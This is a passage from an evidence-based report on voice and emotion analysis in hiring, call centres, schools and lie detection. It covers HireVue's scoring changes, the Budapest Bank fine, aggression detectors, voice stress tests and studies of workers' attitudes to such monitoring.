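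Employers can use the score as a cut-off, as a ranking or as one item in a report. HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments to large employers, reports a total of more than 40 million video interviews in its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). In an older statement, HireVue said that the top-scoring candidates moved on to interviews with people. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told the human resources association SHRM in 2021 that employers generally saw candidates grouped into tiers by likelihood of success.

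In its current guide for employers, HireVue stresses that the employer sets any pass mark and always makes the final decision. That can be true even if no person considers most applicants. If a recruiter opens only the 100 highest-scoring interviews out of 1,000, the score alone has eliminated the other 900.

### What HireVue scored and what it dropped

HireVue used to score candidates' tone of voice. In an undated FAQ, the company described an algorithm that analysed around 25,000 data points, including voice tone, speech rate, facial expressions and eye movements, and compared each candidate with top performers in the same job. Such a model can make a prediction about job performance from the sound of a voice without first labelling the candidate "nervous" or "happy".

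On 6 November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed a complaint, *In re HireVue*, with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC alleged that HireVue acted deceptively by denying that it used facial recognition while analysing facial expressions, and unfairly by feeding data on applicants' "intonation," "inflection" and "emotions" into secret algorithms that applicants could not meaningfully challenge. HireVue said that it analysed expressions but did not identify people by their faces, and that it removed any factor found to cause bias.

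HireVue announced on 12 January 2021 that it had stopped using visual analysis in new models. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that the company did so because nonverbal data added no significant predictive power once software had become better at analysing language. Fortune (2021) reported that nonverbal data had contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

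EPIC, also relying on HireVue's own figures, says that facial expressions determined 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. The two sets of figures may describe different models, but they are compatible, because a feature can change many individual scores while barely improving the accuracy of the predictions. Applicants then gain or lose places because of a feature that adds little accuracy.

Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still analysing intonation after its January announcement. Zuloaga told SHRM that tonality and pauses were small factors under review for bias. On 30 September, Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *The latest leap in Hirevue's assessment technology* that tone and pauses had added little predictive value, and that HireVue would leave them out of new models and remove them from older ones as each came up for review. In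 March 2022, HireVue (2022) stated that its AI tools did not assess the sound or tonality of the voice.

| Date | Face | Tone and pauses | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| January 2021 | Not in new models | Yes | Yes |
| September 2021 | Not in new models | Not in new models; removal from older ones under way | Yes |
| March 2022 | No | No | Yes |

This is fairly strong evidence against tone scoring, because HireVue had a large collection of interviews and a commercial interest in finding that tone worked. But the research was internal, and it concerns what tone adds once the software already has the words. Tone might predict a little on its own and still add nothing, if people who sound enthusiastic also tend to say enthusiastic things.

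HireVue also published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." The auditors examined one representative use, hiring early-career candidates, and told SHRM that this was not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's algorithms. Their conclusion about fairness also doesn't show whether an applicant's tone predicts job performance.

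### German answers to English questions

Journalists have tested interview products by changing factors that should either strongly affect an applicant's score or have no effect on it. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, the reporter Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job through two products, Curious Thing and MyInterview. Curious Thing gave Schellmann 8.5 out of 9 for English competency after an ordinary automated phone interview in English. Schellmann then answered every question by reading aloud the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. A repeat attempt got the same score.

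Given the same German text, MyInterview produced a personality assessment and rated Schellmann a 73% match for the job, in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply. Its transcript turned the German into nonsense English that began "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A psychologist working with MyInterview said the algorithm had taken the personality traits from Schellmann's voice, not from the content of her answers.

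Schellmann had not answered a single question about the job. If the explanation is correct and the software scored her voice, an applicant can do well without saying anything relevant. If it scored the garbled transcript instead, the result is no better. A defender of voice analysis could reply that the score should hold across languages because personality ought to sound the same in any of them. Fred Oswald, an industrial psychologist at Rice University, rejected the method altogether: "We really can't use intonation as data for hiring."

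The test involved only one applicant, so it can't show how often such failures happen. Curious Thing's co-founder said nobody had tested the system in German before.

The same article describes the opposite failure in a video tool. Bavarian Public Broadcasting investigated the German product Retorio and found that it assessed candidates differently when they wore glasses or changed the background. Retorio's co-founder did not know the details of the journalists' method and said the product was an assisting tool, not an automatic filter.

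An employer could run similar checks on a voice product in an afternoon. The score should barely change when the same answer is recorded with a cheap microphone instead of a good one, but it should fall sharply when the speaker reads out a recipe instead of answering the question.

### Transcription errors and discrimination complaints

Hiring assessments that do not score tone can still disadvantage people because of their voice. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a discrimination complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman. Intuit had turned her down for a promotion after a HireVue video interview. According to the complaint, Intuit had refused her request for human captioning, and she received feedback advising her to practise active listening. Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said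 Intuit had not used its AI assessment for this interview.

The complaint is about access and speech recognition. Its technical argument is that automatic transcription works less well for deaf speakers and speakers of some dialects. Mistaking a flat voice for a lack of enthusiasm is a different kind of error. A recruiter can correct a transcription error by replaying the recording, but can check an enthusiasm score only against a personal impression.

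HireVue says its transcription service gets fewer than 10% of English words wrong on average. A two-minute answer of about 300 words would contain 30 errors at a 10% error rate, and 105 at the 35% rate that Koenecke and colleagues measured for Black speakers on other commercial systems in 2020. An employer therefore needs error rates for its own applicants, including those with speech or hearing disabilities. In 2021, Zuloaga acknowledged to Wired that it might be harder to know whether something like a stutter affected the system than to check for bias by gender, race or age.

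HireVue now lets candidates opt out of AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers on the same scale. This option helps only applicants who feel able to use it, and some may not because they worry that opting out will make them look difficult or reveal a disability.

### What inventors proposed and what HireVue sells

Some inventors have proposed going much further than HireVue did. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) analysed 86 US patent applications from 1998 to 2020 that described using emotion recognition on workers or job candidates. Speech was an input in 37 of them, and 11 covered job interviews. Almost all the applications claimed to reveal people's true internal emotions, and Wong and colleagues noted that many treated the output as fact.

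Boyd and Andalibi found 23 applications describing actions that could directly affect someone's employment, including 19 that used the output to evaluate performance. One proposed measuring tiredness, stress, anger, disrespect and "negative attitude to work," and suggested that employers use the results to decide whom to lay off or promote. Another proposed alerting police or medical staff to moods such as "murderous."

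There was little evidence behind these proposals. Of the 86 applications, 41 did not describe their training data. Several systems were designed to detect only anger, conflict or other negative states, so they could record a worker's failures but not successes. One application was unusual in asking people to label the emotions in their own writing, on the grounds that the author may be the only person who knows what those emotions are.

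Companies file patents for many things they never build and have a legal incentive to claim as much as possible. The study therefore shows what inventors considered useful and marketable, which may be quite different from what employers have bought.

HireVue's current products make more limited use of applicants' voices. The guide for employers, which draws on HireVue's 2026 documentation, describes AI-scored interviews that use only the transcript and rate it on 19 competencies, such as adaptability and dependability. HireVue still offers to measure emotional intelligence and emotional stability, but through games. AI Interviewer, a separate product, analyses audio to score English proficiency from features such as fluency and pronunciation. This is not emotion recognition, though a stammer could plausibly lower a fluency score.

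Other companies have built character profiles from speech. AlgorithmWatch's *Defective computing* describes software from the German company Precire that analysed a 15-minute speech sample for word choice, sentence structure and many other indicators. Employers could use the software for recruitment or promotion. EU law now prohibits emotion inference in recruitment, which gives vendors another reason to rely on transcripts.

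### The chain from voice to job performance

Suppose a tool rates applicants for a customer service job by their tone of voice. If it works by recognising emotion, its score depends on three assumptions: that the voice indicates what the applicant feels, that the feeling indicates a lasting trait, and that the trait affects performance.

A passing feeling is weak evidence of a lasting trait, as the earlier example of the raised voice showed. How much the trait matters also depends on the job. Cheerfulness is probably more useful at a hotel reception desk than in a payroll office.

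A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. (Negative values mean that one falls as the other rises.) Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between voice and emotion, 0.3 between emotion and trait, and 0.3 between trait and performance. These numbers are only illustrative. If the links form a single path, with no other connection between voice and performance, the overall correlation is their product:

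0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045

Squaring this gives 0.002, so the voice score would account for about 0.2% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and the employer hires only from the higher-scoring half, about 51.4% of the people hired would be above-average performers, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random.

The score would predict job performance poorly even if the software recognized emotions perfectly. The first correlation would then be 1, but the overall correlation would rise only to 0.09 and the share of above-average performers to about 53%.

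The multiplication fails if voice and performance are connected in some other way. For example, clear speech helps in a call centre whatever the speaker feels, which may partly explain why nonverbal data did slightly better for HireVue's customer-facing jobs. But an employer that needs clear speech can test for it directly, without inferring an emotion or a personality.

A vendor can also bypass the chain by training software on employees' performance records, as HireVue did. The vendor then doesn't have to prove each link, but it must show that the score predicts new applicants' performance. EPIC objected that models built on current top performers can repeat past hiring biases. For example, if a company has hired mainly people with one accent, most of its top performers will have that accent.

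Agreement with human raters is weaker evidence. HireVue reports a correlation of 0.69 between its transcript-based scores and trained experts' ratings across 99,411 answers. The software evidently reproduces much of the experts' judgement, but an employer still needs to know how well that judgement predicts job performance.

### The employers' case

Employers' best argument for automation is that ordinary interviews are poor too. Parker told SHRM that some customers interview thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops, and that "you can't interview 1,000 people the same way manually." Software can apply the same criteria to every candidate at any hour, while managers vary in the questions they ask and the impressions they form.

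Avery and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this argument. They advertised real technology jobs, received 3,296 applications and had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score 1,019 completed interviews. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a recruiter's view of the first answer tended to influence the scores for the rest. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the AI tool's shortlists than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of applicants from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

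A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn. They measured career success by new jobs, employment and seniority, and the AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive of it as the recruiters' scores. Career success is an imperfect measure of performance because other employers' preferences also affect who gets hired.

The tool scored only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings. The recruiters could hear tone, and often see faces, but still made worse predictions. This shows that a tool can outperform recruiters without analysing tone, although it doesn't prove that tone misled them, because people and software differ in other ways. An employer that wants consistency and scale can get both by scoring transcripts.

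In *Voice AI in Firms*, the largest field study of automated interviews, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). Applicants interviewed by the AI agent were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. More of them started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive. The study is sometimes taken as support for AI hiring in general.

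Human recruiters evaluated every interview in the study and made the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test, according to the 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper. The study therefore did not test automated scoring of interviews, including scoring of tone. From the transcripts, Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI agent's interviews were more structured and consistent, and they link this to the agent collecting more information relevant to hiring. The benefit seems to come from asking better questions, which an employer can do without scoring anyone's emotions.

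Automation also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* notes that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human-led ones. Nearly four in five applicants who could choose picked the AI interviewer.

Recorded interviews deterred many more applicants than live ones in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. Of the applicants who faced no interview, 85% confirmed they were still interested, and 68% of those invited to a live online interview with a person took part. Only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it, and those who did not included many of the best-qualified applicants. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. Telling applicants that AI would evaluate their answers made little further difference, so most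 of the loss came from the recorded format itself.

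## Emotion and stress detection in calls, workplaces and public settings

Job applicants usually know that someone is assessing them, but people who phone a bank, work in its call centre or walk down a school corridor may not know that software is analysing their voices. The software may do this whenever they speak.

### Every call to Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank, a Hungarian retail bank, recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software analysed the new recordings and estimated how the customers had felt. The Hungarian data protection authority's account of the system appears in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website.

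The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) explains that the bank's software looked for keywords, silences and moments when people talked over each other, and measured speed, volume and tone. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees went through the list and chose people for customer service to call back and ask what was wrong. The bank kept each recording and its analysis for 45 days, and staff could replay the call.

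A ranking always puts someone at the top, whereas an alarm may not go off at all. Even on a day when nobody was angry, the list would have started with the person who sounded least content, perhaps because of a cold or a noisy street.

The bank did not tell customers about the analysis. Its privacy notice mentioned only quality assurance and complaint prevention, according to *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, by another law firm, CMS. The bank said that telling callers would have made the introduction to each call too long. Customers could not object either, because the system had no technical means of excluding anyone, as the bank knew when it planned the system.

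The recordings also contained employees' voices, and the bank used the results to rate call handlers' work. Lewis Silkin reports that these employees had no system of protections. Unless the bank adjusted for difficult calls, someone who dealt patiently with furious customers could have had a worse record than a colleague who took easier calls.

The authority learned of the analysis during a different procedure. Customers could hardly have complained about something they had never heard of. It opened an investigation in 2021 and issued its decision on 8 February 2022, rejecting several of the bank's defences:

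- The bank said the system stored no identifiable personal data. But each call had a number that led back to the customer.
- The bank's impact assessment said there would be no automated decisions. The authority held that the ranking influenced the employees who chose whom to call, and that this was enough.
- The bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and working efficiently. But it had not properly weighed this against customers' rights, and the authority considered the emotion software too inadequate to serve the bank's aims proportionately.

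Lewis Silkin questions whether the second finding is legally correct, but it seems right about how people use ranked lists, since employees who start at the top may never reach the customer in 900th place.

The bank's own assessment had also rated the analysis as high-risk, but the bank had not put the safeguards it listed into practice. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about 650,000 euros, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with data protection law. Kozma, a lawyer at DLA Piper, calls the fine a record. CMS notes that the authority did not declare all AI analysis of customer calls unlawful, but hinted that only freely given, informed consent could justify processing like this.

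The authority's summary contains no error rate and no information on whether the callbacks helped anyone. A wrong ranking probably meant that a customer got an unnecessary call or didn't get a useful one. Employees had more to lose, because the same uncertain scores affected how the bank judged their work.

### Call-centre and meeting tools in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch data protection authority reviewed newer uses of emotion recognition in the fifth edition of its report on AI and algorithms, dated 15 July 2025 in Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*. According to *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*, in the Dutch trade magazine Security Management, people did not always know that organisations were using emotion recognition on them or which data it relied on. It was also not always clear how the systems recognised emotions or whether the results were reliable.

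The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, noted that a loud voice does not always express anger. He added that even if the technology worked, society would still have to decide democratically whether it wanted such systems, and for what.

Buyers may not know what a product does, because vendors use words such as "sentiment", "frustration" and "empathy" for very different functions. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, describes a customer who phones a bank about an unfamiliar transaction, speaking quickly in a shaky voice. The software labels the caller "frustrated" and sends the call to the customer retention team, where an employee gets a prompt to calm things down. But the caller may be frightened of fraud and need a card blocked.

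Some current products work mainly from words. ITWeb's *United Telecoms launches real-time call transcription, sentiment alerts for SA contact centres* (2026), a press release from a South African phone company, advertises live transcripts and sentiment alerts to any business that regularly handles calls, including small ones. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King announced a headset assistant, Patty, that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you".

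ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* describes a trial some years ago in which at least four British organisations, including Deloitte, a high-street bank, a retailer and parts of the National Health Service, gave staff badges made by Humanyze. The badges tracked location and movement, and estimated stress from the tone of conversations. About 90% of the workers opted in, though some may have found it hard to refuse their employer.

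The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a column from the Financial Times, suggests what companies might want next. Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon one for tracking emotions by voice, and Nvidia one for inferring emotions from audio. The column also recalls that the office-rental company WeWork considered using cameras and listening devices to track moods in its buildings. Its prototype gave a high score even to an uncomfortable smile. That failure concerns faces rather than voices, and WeWork's plan never went ahead.

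As with the hiring patents, these ideas may never become products. The column also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two thirds of large US companies monitor employees. The estimate includes keystroke logging and message reading, so it does not show how many companies analyse voices. But a company that already records its meetings could add emotion scoring without installing new equipment in the room.

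The EU now forbids most emotion inference at work, but the products are still on the market. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* complains that much of the industry issued no recalls or customer warnings, hoping that nobody would enforce the rules soon.

### Aggression detectors in schools and public places

An aggression detector is a microphone with software that alerts security staff when it classifies a voice as angry or fearful, so that help can arrive before a quarrel becomes a fight. It must distinguish threatening voices from other loud sounds that people make, usually without information about who is speaking or why.

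In *Aggression Detectors*, an investigation for the US newsroom ProPublica, Gillum and Kao (2019) tested an aggression detector that used software from the Dutch company Sound Intelligence. Hundreds of schools, hospitals, banks, shops and prisons around the world were using the software. At a school in New York, the device did not respond to a drama student's piercing screams. At a school in Connecticut, it reported a "StressedVoice" when a student with a chest cold had a coughing fit.

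Gillum and Kao found that the software tended to react to rough, strained sounds, including some laughter and cheering. This fits the listening experiments, in which people often confused joyful and frightened cries without context. The students were acting, so the test does not show how often the device would miss a real attack. The false alarms are stronger evidence because the cough was real, and coughing, laughing and cheering are common in schools.

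Schools can now buy devices with similar functions that look like smoke detectors. The Halo 3C, from a company owned by Motorola Solutions, detects vaping in school toilets and can listen for signs of aggression and calls for help. In August 2025, Wired reported that two hackers had found a way to use it to eavesdrop on conversations. Motorola issued a software update. Schools that install such a sensor may therefore be putting a working microphone in a toilet, even though the sensor is not meant to record speech.

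### Voice stress and lie detection

Voice stress analysers are older than most emotion software and are meant to detect lies rather than emotions. The usual theory is that lying causes stress, which alters small tremors in the voice. But even a perfect measure of stress would not detect lies directly, because a practised liar may be calm.

Voice stress tests have been used mainly in police questioning. In 1998, police in Escondido, California, questioned a 14-year-old boy about his sister's murder, gave him a voice stress test and told him it showed he was lying. He confessed. Prosecutors dropped the case after tests found the sister's blood on another man's shirt, and a US appeals court described the interrogation in *Crowe v. County of San Diego* (2010). The voice test was one of several forms of pressure, so it may not have caused the confession on its own, but it gave the police an apparently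 scientific reason to reject the boy's denials.

*Voice Stress Analysis* (Damphousse, 2008) describes the most useful field test, which took place in the Oklahoma County jail and whose results were reported in 2007. Researchers asked 319 recently arrested people whether they had used any of five illegal drugs, including marijuana and cocaine. They analysed the answers with two commercial products, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer and Layered Voice Analysis, and compared the answers with urine tests. Most research on emotional speech has no such independent check of the truth.

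| What the urine test showed | Flagged as deceptive | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The person had lied | 15% | 85% |
| The person had told the truth | 8.5% | 91.5% |

The products correctly identified 15% of liars and 91.5% of honest people. The average of these rates is 53%, barely above the 50% expected from chance. Defenders of the technology object that lying to researchers carries little risk, so the liars may not have been stressed enough. This is a real limitation of the study. But if the method works only when people fear the consequences, then in police interviews it would have to distinguish frightened liars from frightened honest people.

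The devices may seem to work because people lie less when they believe a machine can catch them, even if it can't. In the same study, only 14% of the arrestees lied about recent drug use, compared with 40% in an earlier survey at the jail that used no voice analysis. The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed.

This effect makes insurers' success stories hard to interpret. In 2003, the British car insurer Admiral reported that customers had withdrawn about a quarter of theft claims since it began using voice analysis. Some were probably dishonest, but others may have had genuine claims and not wanted to take a lie detector test. The number of withdrawals doesn't show how many customers were in each group.

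From 2007 to 2010, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions funded pilots of "voice risk analysis" in more than 20 local councils, which used it when people phoned about their benefits. The software took a baseline from the caller's first answers and compared later answers with it. Callers it marked as risky faced more questions or requests for evidence, while others could get a quicker decision. The Guardian reported in November 2010 that the department had spent about £2.4 million on the system and abandoned it because the results did not show that it worked consistently.

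The baseline in these pilots was also weak. A caller's voice may change because the conversation moves from a name and address to a divorce or a lost job. Benefit claims often involve such subjects, so an honest caller could sound different just when the software was checking for lies.

These products are old, and newer software might do better. But sales have continued, and no field result has reversed the jail study's findings. US police departments were still using voice stress analysers in the mid-2020s. The US company Clearspeed sells automated phone interviews to insurers and security organisations, and presents the results as levels of risk. Calling the result "risk" makes it less specific, but an insurer still needs to know how many flagged claims are fraudulent, and how that compares with claims chosen at random.

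### When the listening never stops

Continuous listening produces more errors even if the software's error rate stays the same. A detector that judges every ten seconds of sound makes 2,880 judgements in an eight-hour school day. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the school will get about three false alarms a day from each device. Because real threats are rare, most flags can be false, as in the earlier call-centre example. Staff who repeatedly answer alarms and find only a student coughing may respond more slowly to later ones.

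A device in a corridor also has no baseline for each speaker. An employer could build one from an employee's past calls, but improving the measurement this way would mean more surveillance, because the employer would have to store and analyse the employee's voice over a long period. A new headset, an illness or a move to the complaints desk could still make the baseline misleading.

People also change how they speak when they know that someone is scoring them. In the call centres that Kang studied, for example, bonuses give workers a reason to act pleasant. This is emotional labour, the work of managing one's displayed feelings for an employer. Acting pleasant also makes the score a worse measure of feeling, since an exhausted employee who needs the bonus will try hardest to sound cheerful. In December 2024, EPIC warned the Dutch authority that emotion monitoring discourages people from expressing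 themselves at work and school.

Secret monitoring avoids this problem, but only by taking away the chance to object or correct a mistake. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger of the survey company Qualtrics says that secrecy turns listening to employees into monitoring them. The article is about workplace chat, but his point applies at least as strongly to voices, because people can reread a message before sending it but may sigh without noticing.

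Meta has patented a wearable device that would record people throughout the day and infer their feelings from sounds such as sighs and laughter (Toohey, 2026, *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*). It would also make a transcript and analyse tone, pace, pauses and breathing, according to MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026). The wearer could agree to this, but according to The Irish Times, the device would also record the wearer's surroundings, and colleagues or patients nearby would not have agreed.

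Organisations can find new uses for call recordings they already hold. The Taipei city government gave outside vendors more than 1,400 recordings of calls to its citizen hotline for voice and emotion analysis and product development, without informed consent or proper anonymisation. Lawmakers criticised the lack of a legal review and of any way to opt out. The OECD's *Taipei City Government Shares Citizen Hotline Recordings with AI Vendors Without Consent* (2022), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the case.

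National Australia Bank handled its recordings more carefully when it used Deloitte's software to transcribe calls about deferring loan repayments and analyse their sentiment. iTnews' *NAB runs loan deferral calls through speech analytics* reports that the bank ran the software in its own cloud, under its own privacy and security controls. This reduces the risk of recordings spreading to other companies but does not stop the bank from later using a worried borrower's call for another purpose.

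Reporting only group averages may not protect people either. In May 2026, Italy's data protection authority warned the company Myndoor that its weekly stress reports could let employers identify individuals, as The Privacy Partnership Podcast discusses. It is unclear whether Myndoor uses voice, but the problem would be the same. Suppose a team of five has an average stress score of 4 out of 10. The next week one person is on holiday, the other four scores stay the same, and the average falls to 3. The total has dropped from 20 to 12, so the manager can work out that the absent colleague scored 8.

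### Protecting staff and helping callers

Operators have reasonable aims. Call-centre workers face abuse, and some callers urgently need help from a person. Fisher gives the examples of a bereaved customer closing an account and an elderly customer struggling with an energy bill, neither of whom should get stuck in an automated menu.

Companies also have far more calls than people can review. BNP Paribas says that its insurance subsidiary and partners handle over 20 million customer calls a year, and that listening to and analysing a 15-minute call takes at least half an hour. If every call were that long, reviewing them all would take at least 10 million hours. This is a good argument for some kind of automatic analysis. But the company wants to find weaknesses in its products and services, and it can look for those across thousands of transcripts without inferring how any one caller felt.

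The Japanese company SoftBank has developed a system to protect staff by detecting angry callers and making their voices sound calmer without changing their words. DailyAI reports that an employee began the project after watching a television programme about customers harassing staff. Unlike Budapest Bank's system, it can protect an employee without giving the caller a lasting score. A false alarm would only soften an ordinary voice. The greater danger is that the system could hide distress or a real threat from the person who needs to respond.

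There is much more evidence that the problems exist than that emotion detection achieves these aims. Budapest Bank's system analysed each recording the night after the call, so it could not help a distressed caller during the call. In the spine clinic study, the three systems found only one of the 17 people annotators had labelled sad, afraid or angry. Call-centre software may do better, but a company that wants to find people in distress cannot assume that it does.

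Monitoring may also harm the people it is meant to protect. Trust for London's *Data on our minds* warns that employers often introduce tracking to reduce stress or anxiety, but that it can make them worse. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* similarly argues that many of the harms workers expect from emotion AI are the problems its supporters hope to solve. These findings are largely about what workers perceive or expect, and don't measure how a particular system changes stress. But they are a good reason for an employer to check a system's effect on stress before describing surveillance as a welfare measure.

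Simpler tools can meet some of the same needs. A call centre can give staff a button that summons a supervisor, let them end abusive calls, and offer every caller a quick way to reach a person. It can also search transcripts for statements such as "my husband has died". A search will miss callers who do not mention their situation, but voice analysis might find some of them. To test this, a company could tell callers and staff about the trial, give supervisors live voice-analysis alerts on a random half of calls, and compare how quickly people in difficulty get help and how often staff face abuse between the two halves.

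How employers use the alert also matters. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told the Irish Times columnist that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers did not use them for "negative feedback", and that workers would resist less if they helped make the decision. The same condition could apply to voice alerts. A supervisor who gets one could join the call and offer the employee a break afterwards, and the company could then delete the score so it never reaches a performance review.

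## What applicants and workers say about being assessed

Stanton predicted that workers would resist monitoring less if they helped to decide on it. Researchers have also asked workers and applicants directly about their attitudes, mostly in the United States. Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan co-wrote nearly all of the main studies, so the studies tend to share methods and assumptions, and some share respondents.

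### Who the researchers asked

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six said that their employers used software to infer their feelings or other inner states. These six were three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine didn't know of any such software at their workplace. The interviewers asked these nine to imagine that monitoring they already experienced, such as security cameras, also detected emotions. To avoid leading anyone, the interviewers did not say "AI" or "surveillance" unless the participant did so first.

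Pyle, Roemmich and Andalibi (2024) interviewed 14 US job seekers who had been through job interviews that used emotion inference, such as recorded video interviews. Andalibi summarises the results in *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025). Applicants often cannot tell what a platform analyses, so some of the 14 may have been describing interviews that did not score their tone.

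The surveys are much larger. Between October 2021 and February 2022, Roemmich and Andalibi asked two groups to rate 56 short scenarios for *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*. One group of 300 represented the US population by age, sex and race. The other was 385 people from at least one of three minoritised groups: people of colour, people with current or past mental illness, and trans or non-binary people. In *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed 395 people's written answers to open questions in the same survey. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) describes a separate survey of nearly 600 people in the US that compared 11 uses.

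Only 20 people in all these studies were interviewed because they reported experience of their own, while over 1,200 people answered surveys about uses that the researchers described. The interviews can show what monitoring is like and how it might lead to a person losing a job, and the surveys can show what people expect. Neither can show how often harm happens, which would require following monitored and unmonitored workers and comparing their stress, pay and dismissals. Roemmich and colleagues also relied on workers' accounts of what the software did and did not inspect the employers' systems.

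People may also judge a tool differently once they have tried it. Georgia Tech (2025) reported that Noura Howell and two doctoral students held workshops in Atlanta so that participants could use emotion AI, mostly on faces, before giving their impressions.

None of these studies isolates voice. The teacher's employer analysed both tone and facial expressions, and one customer service representative's employer analysed webcam recordings. Objections about privacy and forced consent probably apply to voice too, because they don't depend on what the software analyses. Findings about misread faces apply less directly, although software could also misread a naturally flat voice.

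### Sounding cheerful for two audiences

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1979. One customer service representative, a Black woman, gave Roemmich and colleagues an example of it. Her employer expected her to sound upbeat in every conversation, even when customers treated her with contempt or refused her help because she was Black. She had to hide her hurt and still solve their problems.

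Her employer also used software to monitor her calls and video in real time. If it rated her as not "perky enough", it prompted her to smile more. She said everything counted towards her metrics and that the monitoring left her drained.

She therefore had to both please the customer and score well with the system, and these goals may conflict. A customer closing a dead parent's account would probably find a perky voice offensive, but a system that rewards cheerfulness would mark down an employee who responded gently.

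Service jobs demanded friendliness long before this software existed, and the people Roemmich and colleagues interviewed accepted that employers care about professional behaviour. They objected to employers trying to find out what they actually felt. Feigning friendliness had given them some privacy, because an employer could require a smile without learning how they felt.

The teacher used acting in this way during remote lessons, lowering her voice and controlling her face so that the software would not detect stress or her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Eventually she felt she wasn't even allowed to be angry, because one bad day could lead to an investigation. Like voice stress tests, such software can have this effect whether or not it works.

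The job seekers reported similar pressure and disliked having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural but might earn a better score. One survey respondent, quoted in The Conversation, expected to spend "a massive amount of energy masking" even when alone in the office and to get less work done as a result.

### Wrong readings and right ones

In the written answers that Corvite and colleagues analysed, 51% of respondents raised concerns about privacy, 36% about wrong inferences that employers would accept at face value, and 33% about unjust employment decisions. These figures count only the people who thought to write about each concern, so more than 36% might have said yes if the survey had asked everyone whether they feared being misread. The figures also don't measure how many people employers have actually misjudged.

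Interviewees described how misreading could happen. A team leader in a factory said that people often thought she was upset when she was happy, and she expected software to misread her face in the same way. An insurance claims adjuster pointed out that someone might be upset at work because of bad news about a relative. Software could identify the emotion correctly, but the employer could draw the wrong conclusion about how the person felt about the job. The job seekers worried that systems would apply the expectation that women smile more than men.

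People also fear being read correctly. The healthcare aide described a colleague who had not told their employer that she was pregnant. The pregnancy affected her mood, and the employer, which used emotion monitoring, criticised her for not being warm enough with patients. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer told her to improve or quit, and she left. This account is second-hand and leaves out the employer's side, but it shows how an accurate reading could do harm. An immigration officer feared that software would expose officers who disagreed with new policies, and that they could lose their jobs as a result.

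Some evidence suggests that people have the same fear outside work. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about what accuracy in emotion recognition meant to them. *Towards Accounting for the Human in Emotion Recognition Technologies*, a summary of a wider research project, reports that people found accurate inferences uncomfortable and a threat to their agency. Neither source is about voice, but if the finding applies there, more accurate software would reduce the fear of wrong inferences and strengthen the fear of accurate ones.

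### Signing the form and disputing the score

Of the six workers who knew about emotion monitoring, only one said the employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that wanted to track employees' emotions by camera. He said that everyone who wanted to keep their job had to sign the form, and that a colleague who did not sign willingly had to leave. A survey respondent quoted in The Conversation called employees' consent "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control over them.

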